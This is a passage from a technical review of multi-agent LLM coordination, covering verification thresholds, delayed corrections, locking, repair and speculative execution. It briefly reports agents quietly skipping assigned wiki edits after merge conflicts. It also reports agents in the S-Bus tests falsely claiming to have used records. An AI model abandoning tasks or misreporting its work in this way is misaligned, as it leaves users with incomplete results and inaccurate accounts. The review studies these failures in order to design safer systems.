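2. If the check confirms the record, the chance that the record is wrong falls to 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%. If the check refutes it, the chance rises to 0.09/0.18, or 50%.
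3. After a refutation, acting costs 0.5θ on average, which is less than the cost of declining if θ is below 20. After a confirmation, acting costs about 0.0122θ, which is less than the cost of declining if θ is below 820.
4. For any θ between 20 and 820, B therefore acts after a confirmation and declines after a refutation. The average cost is 1 + 0.01θ + 0.18 × 10, or 2.8 + 0.01θ.
5. That is less than 0.1θ, the cost of acting without a check, when θ is above about 31. It is less than 10, the cost of declining, when θ is below 720.

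So B should act if θ is below about 31, check if it is between 31 and 720, and decline without checking if it is above 720. The table gives average costs for four values of θ.

| θ | Act now | Use the 90% check, then decide | Decline | Best of these three | Wait for a certain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 | Act | 1.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 3.3 | 10 | Check | 2 |
| 500 | 50 | 7.8 | 10 | Check | 2 |
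| 10,000 | 1,000 | 11 | 10 | Decline | 2 |

B should skip the check when the stakes are very high or very low, because the result would not change its decision. At θ = 10,000, even a confirmed record leaves an average loss of 122 from the deletion, so B would decline whatever the result. At θ = 15, even a refuted record leaves an average loss of 7.5, which is less than 10, so B would act either way. When θ is between 720 and 820, a confirmation would change B's decision, but the check would add more loss than it avoids on average.

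Wang and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. The check changes B's 10% doubt to either 1.2% or 50%, but the average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs, is still 10%. If B will delete the table whatever the result, its average loss from deleting stays at 0.1θ, and running the check only adds to the total. A program that scored each check by how far it lowers the average risk of a fixed action would therefore never run one. Information is valuable only if it can change the decision, a principle that Wang and colleagues credit to Ronald Howard's 1966 work.

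If the check is perfect (r = 1), the upper limit disappears and the proposition reduces to the basic rule. For the deletion, a single check at this price is worth running only if it is right more than 99.2% of the time.

Several weaker checks can do the same job if their errors are independent. Suppose B runs up to three 90% checks and declines at the first refutation. All three confirm the record about 66% of the time. The chance that it is wrong is then about 0.015%, so the average loss from deleting is 1.5. The average loss for the whole procedure, including the checks, is about 7, compared with 10 for declining. Two confirmations are not enough, because the average loss from deleting would still be 13.7. A program that considers checks one at a time would not find this plan. Wang and colleagues built a gate, which is a check outside the model that can hold back an action, and tested it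 in simulated environments. Their gate, AMV-Guard, looks at most two checks ahead, so it would decline with these numbers.

By the same reasoning, a record is worth checking only if an error in it would change the loss. Wang and colleagues call such a record *critical*. They call a record *relevant* if it relates to the task, and *action-supporting* if the correctness of the action depends on it. In Khan's experiment with stale values, the reviewer and the editor both read an outdated value, but it was critical only for the reviewer.

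### From one agent's memory to other agents' records

Wang and colleagues model a single agent that relies on its own stored memory. They do not extend their proposition to records written by another agent, or test it on them. The algebra still holds for such records, since it uses only probabilities and costs, but some of the assumptions become less plausible.

These decision models assume that a check provides information without changing the world. With several agents, agent A may wipe the copy just after agent B checks it, so B still needs protection against stale reads.

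A memory from an earlier session only gets older, while A may still be working on the copy. If so, B may receive a confirmation or correction without asking, and how much B loses by waiting depends on how long A usually takes.

Several agents may also rely on the same record. Suppose ten agents each have θ = 15. A fully reliable check would save each agent p(θ − κ) = 0.5, so if c = 1, no agent would run the check for its own benefit alone. But one check would serve all ten and save the group 5. Sharing the check helps in this way only if c measures the resources used to run it. If c is mostly delay, all ten agents incur it.

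### Guesses and apologies

Many engineers of large systems would rather act early and deal with the mistakes. *Building on Quicksand* (Helland and Campbell, 2009) explains this preference through the history of backups. In 1984 the Tandem NonStop, a computer that could survive the failure of any single part, copied every write to a backup processor before acknowledging it. By 1986 it waited to confirm the copy only when a transaction committed. This was much faster, but if a processor failed, the system aborted the transactions in progress. With a backup in a distant data center, even one wait per transaction is too slow for most installations, so the main system tells the user that the transaction has committed before sending the log to the backup. If the main system crashes in between, the backup carries on without a transaction that the user believes is final.

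In such a system, even a commit is a kind of guess. Helland and Campbell suggest that all computing consists of "memories, guesses, and apologies". A machine's memory covers only the events that have reached it, so any action based on that memory is a guess. When the guess turns out to be wrong, the business apologizes, either through software written for the purpose or by passing the problem to a person. Helland and Campbell see the choice as one between waiting every time and occasionally having to apologize.

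They don't recommend guessing in every case. In one example, a bank with several copies of its accounts clears checks under $10,000 locally and consults all the copies for larger ones. A bookseller ships a *Harry Potter* novel based on a local inventory count, but the only Gutenberg Bible "requires strict coordination". These are thresholds on θ, as in the basic rule. For example, $10,000 is the right threshold if consulting the other copies costs a dollar and catches a bad check once in every 10,000 times, assuming the bank loses the full amount of a bad check and κ is negligible.

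So the disagreement is mostly about typical values. Helland and Campbell think that c grows quickly with distance and that θ is usually modest, because businesses already have procedures for correcting mistakes. They also point out that businesses that wait will still sometimes have to apologize. For example, a warehouse can reserve its last copy of a book for a customer and then run over it with a forklift. No coordination between databases would have revealed that in advance, so p should count only the errors that waiting for an answer could reveal.

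Some designs avoid both waiting and guessing. If two servers sell from a stock of 1,000 books, each can receive 500 to sell independently. Neither can sell a book that the other has already sold, but one may turn customers away while the other still has stock. Helland and Campbell call this over-provisioning. With over-booking, each server instead sells from the whole stock, and the firm apologizes when both sell the last copy.

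Whether an agent can act early also depends on how the software records its work. The bank can clear checks in any order because the final balance is the same, and each check has a number, so a duplicate does no harm. An agent that emails a report has no protection against duplicates unless each request has its own identifier. Somebody also has to notice when an apology is due. A bounced check comes back to the bank automatically, but in Khan's sessions without dependency tracking, the executor's result always stayed in place after the supervisor had retracted the plan. Guessing is therefore a reasonable policy for drafts and emails that a later message can correct, if the system tracks who relied on what. It is a bad policy for the orders table because an apology can't restore the orders.

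### Corrections that arrive late

An agent that acts early relies on a later correction, and the shared state keeps changing until the correction arrives. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asks whether late corrections can themselves cause trouble. In the model, each agent holds a numerical estimate. In every round the agents move toward one another's estimates, and a verifier pushes each one toward the truth, but on the basis of what the agent believed *d* rounds ago. If the agents influence one another equally in both directions, the errors of the whole group can be split into separate components, each of which follows the equation

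e(t+1) = a·e(t) − b·e(t−d) + f.

Here e(t) is the error in round t, and *a* is the part of it that remains after the agents confer. *b* is the strength of the correction, and *f* is the constant pull in the wrong direction from faulty agents.

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and f = 0, an initial error of 10 halves each round if there is no delay, falling to 5, 2.5 and then 1.25. With a delay of five rounds, the verifier keeps subtracting 5 for the original error long after the agents have corrected it. The error reaches zero in round 2 and −22.5 in round 7, then swings back to 46.25, and each later swing is larger than the one before.

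For a close to 1, the error dies out only if

b < 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)),

with the angle in radians. The limit on b is 2 without a delay, 1 for a delay of one round, about 0.62 for two rounds and 0.28 for five. So the later the correction, the gentler it has to be. The limit is less strict if the agents are close to reliable peers, which lowers a. With a = 0.5 and a delay of two rounds, b can be as high as 0.78. Weak correction has a cost too. If faulty agents keep pushing, a stable group settles at an error of f/(1 − a + b), which gets larger as b gets smaller.

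These formulas are exact for the model, but the model leaves out a lot. It assumes that the verifier is always right. It also requires the agents to influence each other, which excludes a chain in which B reads A's log but A never reads B's.

The first version of *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (June 2026) claimed that experiments on five open models had confirmed the predicted swings. Three agents answered eight questions by estimating quantities whose true values the experimenter knew. A program suggested an estimate to each agent by subtracting half of an earlier error from the agent's current estimate. The prompt included instructions to follow the suggestions and the other agents, and to use no outside knowledge. With the long delay, the group's estimate overshot the truth in 96% to 100% of runs for the five models, compared with 0% to 4% with the short delay.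 A sixth model, Mistral-Nemo, overshot in 58% of runs with the long delay and in none with the short one.

Itkin revised the paper in September 2026, keeping these percentages but withdrawing part of the interpretation. Because of an indexing error, the delays described as one and six rounds were actually zero and five. More importantly, the program imposed the correction formula on the agents. The experiment therefore shows that language models will pass on a badly timed correction if told to follow it, but not that ordinary fact-checking among agents fits the equation.

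The June version also reported that the effect vanished when agents answered factual questions with a verifier that had evidence. It argued that an estimate of a quantity can be too high or too low, so a late correction can push it past the truth. The error of a factual answer was its distance from the correct answer, and a distance can't fall below zero. On this account truth is "absorbing", meaning that a late correction can't push agents past the right answer once they reach it.

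The revision limits this argument to groups without a persistent source of error. If faulty agents keep pushing, they drive the error up from zero again, and the correction again comes too late. Itkin gives an example in which the error never becomes negative but still cycles forever through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1.

After the new factual experiment, it is an open question whether grounded factual answering removes the effect. Three agents answered 400 questions while four fixed peers gave wrong answers, and the verifier worked either immediately or with a five-round delay. The agents declined to answer so often that the delay could have made errors either more or less variable. The share of correct answers was 59.8% without the delay and 61.2% with it on one question set, and 78.1% and 79.1% on the other. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

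Reviewers can prevent some duplicate corrections with little effort by giving the correct value or naming the version of the record their note refers to. Suppose a reviewer notes only that the row count is 20 too low, and A has already added the missing 20 when the note arrives. If A follows the note, the count will be 20 too high.

### Inputs that are hard to know

The calculation is simple, but several of its inputs are difficult to obtain. For the deletion, B needs to know whether p is above or below one in 10,000. If A's records are independent, B would need about 30,000 of them without an error to be 95% confident that p is below that level. Few teams will have such a history for one agent and one type of record, and a new model or prompt makes the old history less informative.

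Asking the model how confident it is doesn't help much. Wang and colleagues found an average gap of about 32 percentage points between raw confidence and how often stored claims were wrong. A gate that relied on raw confidence ran no checks and approved a harmful action in 66% of cases. After they fitted the estimates to past outcomes, the gap fell to 8 points, and the gate approved no harmful actions in that test. They also keep every estimate between 1% and 99%. With a floor of 1%, the basic rule would never allow an immediate deletion at θ = 10,000, which seems sensible because so little is known about rarer errors.

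The reliability of the check is even harder to estimate, because the checker may make the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose a checker is right 90% of the time overall but, like A, only counts rows, so it approves half of the faulty copies. After a confirmation, the chance that the record is wrong is then 5.6%, compared with 1.2% if the errors were independent. With the same costs as before, checking is worthwhile only for θ between 40 and 160, instead of between 31 and 720. If θ is 500 and B assumes the errors are independent, it would run the check, trust a confirmation and act, when it should have declined.

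The plan with three checks has the same problem. If all three checkers run the same model on the same evidence, the second and third confirmations may add almost nothing. A different method, such as comparing the totals of the amounts column, is likely to be more useful than having the same model read the evidence again. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system only approximates overlap. When one check covers several conditions, the system applies a single yes-or-no result to all of them.

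The party that acts on a guess may not bear the loss if the guess is wrong. In Helland and Campbell's bank example, you deposit a $100 check from your brother-in-law, and the bank credits your account immediately because you are a good customer. The check bounces, and the bank takes back $130, including a fee. The bank guessed that the check would clear, but Helland and Campbell note that you are more likely than the bank to bear the loss, so a bank that counted only its own losses would guess too often.

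An agent's operator is in a similar position. If B's operator counts only its own inconvenience, θ for the deletion might be 15, and under the basic rule B would then delete the table at once, even though the customers could lose 10,000. Caution can also harm outsiders, since users go unserved when an agent declines legitimate requests. Wang and colleagues note that their simulations leave out reputational damage, delayed effects and harm to people downstream. They recommend that anyone who sets the losses by hand document them and have them audited, because a wrong value changes which actions go ahead but produces no visible error.

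## System experiments: locking, restarting or repairing

The decision rules above apply before B acts. Once two agents' actions conflict, the software that runs them can make one wait, restart one, or tell one what has changed so that it can fix its own work. Lyu and colleagues compared all three responses on the same tasks, including the Kubernetes case above, in which the canary (a trial deployment) ended up with a faulty image.

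### The canary case, second by second

The repair agent had three services to fix, among them one called geo, whose image the release agent was copying for the canary.

| Time | Repair agent | Release agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Lists the deployments and finds three on the wrong image | |
| 4.5 s | | Reads geo's image, which is still the faulty one |
| 6.1 s | | Creates the canary with that image |
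| 8.2 s | Restores the right image on the three services | |

The canary had no running copies yet, so nothing would have failed until the next release sent users to it. Lyu and colleagues argue that no stronger model would have acted differently, because every read was accurate when the agent made it. That seems too strong, because the repair agent's closing check listed the new canary and the agent decided it was not part of the incident. A more careful agent might have looked at the canary's image.

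Lyu and colleagues replayed the case under different methods.

| Method | Time | Canary's image | What the release agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Right | Worked undisturbed |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Faulty | Copied the faulty image |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Right | Deadlocked, then started again |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Right | Failed validation, then started again |
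| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Right | Changed one field |

Under locking, both agents began by reading widely and took shared locks on what they read. The release agent then needed to add a canary to the set of deployments that the repair agent had locked, while the repair agent needed to change geo, which the release agent had locked. After about 16 seconds, each was waiting for the other. The system aborted the release agent, which restarted and then waited at its first read until the repair agent committed. The release agent spent about 21 seconds suspended and did all its work twice.

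Under optimistic control, both agents ran to the end. But the release agent had listed everything in its part of the cluster, so all three repairs invalidated its read set, although only the repair to geo mattered. The abort did not indicate which repair mattered. The agent discarded about 32 seconds of work and rebuilt the canary from scratch.

Under CoAgent, the release agent received a notice with geo's name and new image as soon as the repair took effect. It read geo again, corrected the canary's image with one command and kept everything else. It finished this 6.4 seconds after the repair agent's write, and the whole run used 20% more tokens than running the agents one at a time.

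### What a lock or a restart costs an agent

In *ATCC*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how a flight-booking agent uses a database. Its transactions averaged about 20 seconds, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for an ordinary background transaction, so a lock held from start to finish blocks others tens of thousands of times longer. The agent issued 4 to 20 queries per booking and often had to repeat 8 to 15 of them after an abort. The worst abort wasted about 100,000 tokens.

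When Zhou and colleagues gave the agent the same request again, less than half of the plan stayed the same. Some databases retry a failed transaction after locking the records it accessed the first time. That works for a fixed program, but an agent may need different records on its second attempt.

Deadlocks are also no longer rare, because agents tend to read widely before they write. Lyu and colleagues counted 0.81 deadlocks per trial on tasks they had chosen to conflict. To break a deadlock, the system must abort one agent and undo its writes, but a live cluster has no general way to undo them.

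These results look worse than the low session costs Khan measured for validation, partly because nobody redid the discarded work in one of Khan's workflows.

### How CoAgent replaces the restart with a repair

CoAgent is a layer of software between the agents and the system they act on. Every tool call passes through it.

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent ranks them. The final state must match what they would have produced by running one at a time in that order.
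2. When an agent reads something, it sees the writes of agents ranked before it but not of those ranked after it. CoAgent keeps old copies of files for this purpose. For things it can't copy, such as the list of running programs, it saves the output of the read after every write. If neither is possible, it temporarily undoes the later-ranked writes.
3. Writes take effect immediately. If an earlier-ranked agent writes to an object that a later-ranked one has already changed, CoAgent undoes the later write, applies the earlier one and then puts the later one back on top. If the later write replaces the whole value anyway, CoAgent only logs the earlier one.
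4. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has read, the later-ranked agent gets a notice before its next step. Its model decides whether the plan still holds. The agent can carry on, or redo the operations that depended on the old value.
5. An agent can commit only after it has dealt with all its notices.

The reader in step 4 acts on values without waiting to find out whether they are final, and corrects itself later. Helland and Campbell recommend much the same for businesses.

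Notices go only from earlier-ranked agents to later-ranked ones, because two-way notices can keep agents revising their writes forever. Suppose x and y are both 8. The first agent must set x to half of y, and the second must set y to half of x. If each is notified of the other's writes, both values fall to 4, then 2, then 1, and the agents never finish. With one-way notices, the first agent sets x to 4 and receives no notices. The second sets y to 4, is notified that x is now 4, changes y to 2 and stops. Running the first agent to completion and then the second gives the same result.

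A command such as "drop database" destroys the information needed to reverse it, so each CoAgent tool that writes data has three parts. *Prepare* saves what a reversal would need, in this case a dump of the database's structure and rows. *Execute* makes the change. *Reverse* restores the earlier state from the saved material, and CoAgent can run it without asking the agent.

Some tools, such as those that send external mail or make payments, have effects that cannot be undone. CoAgent makes only these writes wait. It refuses the calls until every earlier-ranked agent has committed, then tells the caller it may proceed. *Atomix* and *Cordon*, two other systems, also hold back such actions.

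In the orders table example, the prepare step would save the original table before B deleted it, so B could get the orders back even if A's copy was faulty. But CoAgent clears the saved material when the agent's session commits, so the saved original would be gone if someone discovered the faulty copy the next morning. B would also get no notice if A's record was false from the start and nobody had changed it.

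CoAgent also needs information about what each tool reads and writes, which it can't get from a free-form shell command. A separate agent, the ToolSmith, therefore builds suitable tools on request. It may read the target system but not change it. Lyu and colleagues tested the ToolSmith on 71 cluster-maintenance tasks, starting with no tools, and it built 25. The agent using them solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an ordinary shell, and needed about 20% less time and 14% less money. The researchers attribute this gain to the tools guiding the agent toward likely faults, so it has little to do with collisions.

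### Results on ten colliding workloads

For the main experiment, Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office with calendars, email and customer records, and five from AIOpsLab, in which agents repair faults in a live cluster. The tasks in these benchmarks don't interfere with one another, so the researchers paired each with a new task that would interfere with it. They ran each pair ten times under each method, using DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model. A trial counted as correct if its final state matched the result of running the two agents one after the other, in either order. It counted as a failure if the system aborted the same agent five times.

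| Method | Speed compared with serial | Tokens compared with serial | Conflicts and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About the same | 87% of trials wrong |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | 5 of 100 trials wrong after a misjudged notice |

So locking saved almost none of the time that running agents in parallel should save, and restarting was slower than running them one after the other. If tasks collide this often and repair isn't available, running them one after the other is the better choice because it is about as fast and uses fewer tokens.

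The experiment covers only two agents at a time, on tasks built to collide, so it doesn't measure how often agents collide in practice. Yang and colleagues think collisions are common. They attribute the "inter-agent misalignment" behind 36.9% of failures in MAST, the public collection of traces, to stale reads and inconsistent state. They also cite the Silo-Bench benchmark, where agents that submitted too early accounted for 37.2% of failures, and attribute this to the lack of a point where agents wait for each other.

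That reading of MAST is hard to reconcile with Khan's search of the same collection, which found no stale generation and few shared records that could have produced it. The two are consistent only if messages between agents count as shared state, as Yang and colleagues propose, but that definition would make much ordinary miscommunication a concurrency problem.

They also cite a more direct comparison from CAID, a coding system. A single agent scored 57.2%. Multiple agents sharing one workspace scored slightly lower, at 55.5%, but agents with separate workspaces and a check before merging scored 63.3%.

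### Detecting a conflict from an agent's requests

The simplest way to detect a conflict is to give each record a version number. When an agent saves a record, it states which version it read, and the server refuses the write if the record has changed since then. Web servers have offered this check since 1999. It prevents lost updates, but it covers only the record that the agent is writing, so it would have missed the stale read behind the canary.

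*S-Bus* extends the check to everything the agent has fetched. Agents read and write shared text through a web server, which logs each record they request and its version. The server uses this log as the read set for validation, so agents need no extra code to declare what they have read. Suppose one agent has read in a shared description that the database is PostgreSQL and is writing a migration for it. Another agent changes the description to SQLite. The server rejects the migration, and the first agent has to reread the description and write a new migration.

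In one test, four agents designed a data pipeline together. Each wrote its own component and read all four. Over 80 trials, 590 of 639 commits rested on an outdated version when the *S-Bus* server only counted conflicts, and none of 638 did when it enforced the check. In other tests, the server blocked all 9,304 deliberately stale writes, while between 56% and 62% of such writes corrupted the shared state with the check off. The established databases PostgreSQL and Redis also prevented all corruption when the test used their own conflict checks, so the advantage of *S-Bus* is mostly convenience.

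In the pipeline test, this protection made agents retry often. Each trial needed about 16 commits, and the server rejected an average of 14 to 16 attempts per trial, or about one for each successful commit. If an agent has to write its text again after each rejection, its work roughly doubles.

The check adds even more time when all the agents write to the same record. With four agents, these runs took 122 to 154 seconds with the check and 37 to 45 seconds without it. With 16 agents, 85.6% of attempts failed. If failures are independent, an agent has about a 54% chance of succeeding within the default limit of five tries (*S-Bus* gives 47%, but 1 − 0.856⁵ is 0.54). It would need about 19 tries for a 95% chance.

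An agent often relies on text it fetched many steps ago. In *S-Bus*'s main workload, only 26.1% of the records that agents used had been requested in the same step, and the rest came from their conversation history. Keeping the log for the whole session helps because a record fetched at step 5 is still in the log when the agent uses it at step 12. The session log contained 99.8% of the records that agents said they had used, but agents also claimed to have used many records that they hadn't. A human annotator put the share of false claims at 49%, and a language model put it at 32%. After correcting for these claims, *S-Bus* puts its coverage of the reads that mattered below 70%.

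A check that prevented every data conflict did not make the resulting text more coherent. When each agent had its own record, a language-model judge found the results coherent in all trials, whether or not the agents had read outdated versions. When agents wrote to one shared record, the judge found contradictions in 100% of results with the check on and 85.6% with it off. The check saved every agent's contribution, including those that disagreed, while without it agents overwrote one another's work and removed some of the contradictions.

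### Switching from optimism to locks partway through

A system can switch between locking and restarting during a task. Zhou and colleagues noticed that their flight-booking agent worked in phases, starting with broad searches and then narrowing down the options before booking. The broad searches made up about half of its queries and mostly touched data that rarely changes. The booking phase touched only 3% of the rows but made over 90% of the writes. An abort wastes little work during the early searches but a lot just before the booking.

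ATCC, a modified database, starts every transaction without locks. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) decides when to begin locking, based on signals such as the pauses between queries, the number of retries and the share of heavily used records. Before locking a record that the agent read earlier, ATCC checks that the record hasn't changed since. Once the record is locked, only a higher-priority transaction can invalidate the read.

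A transaction's priority rises with the number of queries, the time spent waiting or reasoning, and the number of retries. A transaction can take a lock from one with lower priority, which then aborts. So if two agents collide, the one that has done less work usually starts again. Writes stay private until the transaction commits, and short transactions can meanwhile read the last committed value without waiting.

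Zhou and colleagues tested ATCC on two standard database benchmarks. YCSB consists of simple reads and writes, and TPC-C imitates a wholesale supplier processing orders and payments. In both, 80% of the clients imitated agents and the rest ran short transactions. They also ran the flight-booking task with a real model. The table compares ATCC mainly with Silo, an optimistic method, and Wound-Wait, a locking method.

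| Workload | Result for the agents' transactions |
|---|---|
| YCSB, few conflicts | Throughput about 3% below Silo |
| YCSB, many conflicts | 2.2 times the throughput of Wound-Wait; Silo close to zero |
| TPC-C, 100 warehouses | All methods scale almost equally well |
| TPC-C, 1 warehouse | 2.2 times the throughput of Wound-Wait, over 10 times that of the rest |
| Flight booking | 2 times the throughput of Wound-Wait, 2.5 times that of Silo |

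Switching therefore gains little when conflicts are rare. But when they are common, a purely optimistic database can have high total throughput while its agents get nothing done, and an operator watching only the total would miss the problem. Silo's total stayed high because short transactions kept finishing, but each one that finished invalidated the slow agents' reads.

The benchmark results call for some caution. The imitation agents paused for 1 to 20 milliseconds between operations, so a transaction of ten operations lasted about a tenth of a second, while a real booking took around 20 seconds. The benchmark token figures are also estimates, calculated from the abort rate at 2,703 tokens per operation. By this estimate, ATCC used about 35,000 tokens per transaction under heavy contention and Silo over 500,000. The gap was smaller in the flight-booking test, which is closer to real use.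 There, ATCC used about 13,000 tokens and Silo 33,000.

ATCC works inside a database, where writes can stay private until the commit. It would not help with the canary, because a cluster has no private copy. It also has no step where the agent judges whether a conflict matters.

### Locks that expire while the model is writing

If an agent crashes while holding a lock, other agents that need the lock could wait forever. A common remedy is a *lease*, which is a lock with a time limit. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) describes a coordination protocol with a default lease of 30 seconds. If the holder has not committed by then, the server treats the holder as crashed, returns the record to its last committed version and releases the lock.

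Parakhin found that on slow cloud machines, where the model took more than 20 seconds to respond under load, the lease sometimes ran out before the model had finished writing. The server then reverted a valid write from an agent that was working normally. Parakhin has no formula for the right time limit, since that would require knowing how response times vary. A 30-second limit looks short compared with the 10 to 60 seconds that bookings took under optimistic control in Zhou and colleagues' measurements. A longer lease would save more slow writes, but everyone would wait longer after a real crash. An agent's software could instead renew the lease while the model is still responding.

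Parakhin's main aim was to save tokens. Under the protocol, an agent fetches a shared document again only if it has changed, instead of receiving the full text at every step. In simulations, this cut the tokens used to keep documents up to date by between 84% and 95%. The simulations used no language models, and Parakhin chose the access patterns by judgement. The protocol also lets agents work from an outdated version for a limited number of steps. Setting the limit to zero makes them check before every read, which Parakhin says removes the savings.

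### Keeping the work of an aborted agent

Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, published by the database company Chroma, describes the company's own product Foundation, in which a group of agents turns coding records and company data into a shared wiki. An early version used Git to resolve conflicts and, according to Escriva, threw away more finished work than anything else the company tried. In three of the eight cases described, the agent gave up after repeated conflicts, and in four it gave up because the page had changed since the agent last read it. The edit was unnecessary in only one case. One agent wrote, "Rather than fight the merge, let me just skip the root page update."

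These agents did the research but left out the result. A conventional database client would have kept retrying because its program includes a retry loop. Here the model decided whether to retry, and it went on with the rest of its task instead.

Chroma's replacement, called Fission, locks each page when an agent first reads it. An agent with an older batch of data can take a lock from one with a newer batch, as in Wound-Wait, but the agent that loses the lock keeps what it has already written. When it retries, it finds its earlier edits and continues from there. One agent found on its second attempt that a section about a server failure was already there, with the right sources.

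The wiki can therefore show only some of an agent's intended changes. Escriva considers that acceptable, because a valid edit to one page is useful even if the edit to the next page is late. The same method would be dangerous for a bank transfer, or for an agent that had deleted a table and lost its lock before restoring the copy. Foundation's agents also keep a to-do list, which in Chroma's experience leads them to write in an order that still makes sense if they stop partway.

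Escriva gives no figures for how much work Fission saves or how many errors remain in the wiki, and Chroma has reason to present its product well. The failures under Git are more informative because Chroma had less reason to exaggerate them. Yang and colleagues suggest giving agents details of a conflict instead of just telling them to retry, which might have kept some of these agents from giving up.

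### When the model dismisses a real conflict

CoAgent relies on the model's judgement where a database would use a mechanical check. In 5 of 100 trials, the agent received a correct notice, wrongly decided that it didn't concern its task and carried on. The protocol doesn't detect this mistake, so the notice counts as handled and the agent can commit as usual. The proof that CoAgent's results match a serial order assumes that agents judge every notice correctly, so the guarantee no longer holds after such a mistake.

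With only 100 trials, the true rate for these tasks could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, but they tested only one model on the colliding tasks.

Whether a 5% error rate is acceptable depends on what a mistake costs. Repair used 1.15 times the tokens of a serial run and optimistic control used 1.83 times, so repair saved 0.68 times the tokens of a serial run. If a wrongly dismissed conflict causes a loss of θ, the average loss is 0.05θ. Assuming that restarting always gives the right result, repair is the better choice on tokens alone only if θ is less than about 14 times the token cost of a serial run. In the ToolSmith test, which used a larger model, a task cost about one cent, so 14 runs with two agents would cost less than a dollar. Sending users to a known-bad image would cost far more.

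Repair also saves time, which is a better argument for it. In the canary case, it finished 31 seconds sooner than optimistic control. That may be worth the risk if people are waiting for the result and someone will notice a mistake, as with a draft report. The risk is much harder to justify for an unattended change to a live system.

Holding back unrecoverable tools doesn't solve this problem. CoAgent lets an agent send an email or make a payment only after all earlier-ranked agents have committed, so by then the agent has received every notice that could affect its decision. But if it has wrongly dismissed one of them, it will still make the wrong payment. For these few actions, it would be safer not to let the model decide whether a change matters. If anything the agent had read changed before the payment, the system could make it plan the payment again from current values. This would bring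 back some of the repeated work of restarting, but only for actions that nobody can undo.

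## Experiments on running ahead and undoing

Under CoAgent, an agent repairs its own work when a record it relied on changes. A system can instead keep that work provisional and discard all of it if the record turns out to be wrong. This is *speculative execution*, in which later steps start before an earlier one is confirmed. Processors have long worked this way, and it appeals to agent designers because checking a model's output can take longer than producing it.

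### Continuing while a verifier works

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) applies speculation to workflows in which each step is a model call, sometimes with tools, whose output feeds later steps. A *verifier* checks a step's output and may revise it. For example, a larger model can criticize the answer, or the same model can answer several times and keep the majority answer. In the paper's measurements, a single verifier made an output take up to 28.9 times as long and cost up to 53.2 times as much.

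Verifying only some steps therefore makes sense. To choose them, the researchers damaged one step at a time and measured how much the final result suffered. They changed the step's instructions, removed context from earlier steps or replaced its output with a faulty one. Across more than 15,000 runs, errors in the last step did the most harm because no later step could correct them. Errors in the first step were the next most harmful, since misreading an instruction there can cause errors throughout the workflow. Among the middle steps, those that combined many inputs were the most vulnerable. Sherlock therefore assigns verifiers to the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs, until the budget runs out. A trained selector picks the type of verifier for each step.

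In Sherlock, when a step finishes, its verifier starts in the background and the next steps start immediately on the unverified output. These next steps are in the same position as agent B when it reads A's unchecked record about the copy. Sherlock lets them run ahead only if they can finish within the time the verifier takes. If the verifier takes 30 seconds and the next three steps take 10, 15 and 20 seconds, the first two can run ahead because they take 25 seconds together. The third has to wait because it would bring the total to 45 seconds.

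If the verifier changes the output, the early work may be useless. The expected waste is

(1 − m) × (cost of the steps that ran ahead, including their own verifiers),

where m is the *match rate*, the share of cases in which the verified output matches the original. If the two early steps cost 3 cents each, the expected waste is 1.2 cents at m = 0.8 and 5.4 cents at m = 0.1. Both values are realistic. Match rates were commonly above 0.6 for instruction-following, coding and math, but some verifiers had rates of only 0.10 to 0.13 on tasks that required tools.

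A high match rate doesn't mean that the outputs are true. A verifier that approves everything has a match rate of 1 and an expected waste of zero, but it lets every false record through. Verifiers can also reduce accuracy. In one test, accuracy on tool tasks fell from 65.8% without verification to 39.7% when a judge model wrote a new answer based on several attempts. A system that treated such answers as corrections and rolled back to them would often discard good work and redo it from a worse starting point.

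### What rollback does, and how much time Sherlock saves

After a revision, Sherlock compares the old and new outputs. If they are similar enough, it keeps the work already based on the old output. Otherwise it discards all of that work and reruns the affected steps with the corrected output.

The comparison has to be fast, so Sherlock uses ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words two texts share in the same order. The score worked fairly well for recognizing equivalent answers in instruction-following and tool tasks, but it was useless for code and math, where Sherlock always rolls back.

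Even in ordinary language, word overlap is a risky test for the kind of records agents share. The sentences "the copy holds 40,000 rows and passed the check" and "the copy holds 40,000 rows and failed the check" share eight of their nine words, which gives a score of 0.89. With a threshold below that, Sherlock would keep everything built on the false version.

The table shows how much time speculation saved on average, compared with waiting for the same verifiers.

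| Benchmark | Saving until all steps had run | Saving until the final output was verified |
|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection (following instructions) | 51.4% | 21.9% |
| OMEGA (math) | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 62.9% | 48.7% |

The last column is the relevant one for anyone who needs a confirmed result. The paper's abstract reports its best value, 48.7%. The saving also varies between runs, and at the 99th percentile of running times on OMEGA it was only 5.5%.

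Ro and colleagues also report that verifiers raised accuracy by 18.3% on average, and that verification cost 26.0% less than with AFlow, which finds workflows through a Monte Carlo search. These gains come from choosing where and how to verify, so a system that waited for each verifier could have them too. The speculation results cover only time, so we don't know how closely actual waste matched the formula. The main model had only 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might need fewer corrections.

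### Guessing the next action

In Sherlock, the record already exists but may be wrong. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) covers an earlier stage, when the slow step has not yet produced anything.

1. A slow "actor", which can be a strong model, a tool or a person, starts the current step.
2. Meanwhile, a fast "speculator" guesses one or more possible results.
3. For each guess, the system works out which call would come next and launches it.
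4. The actor's real result then determines the next call. If the system has already launched that call, it uses the answer and drops the others. If not, it makes the call as usual.

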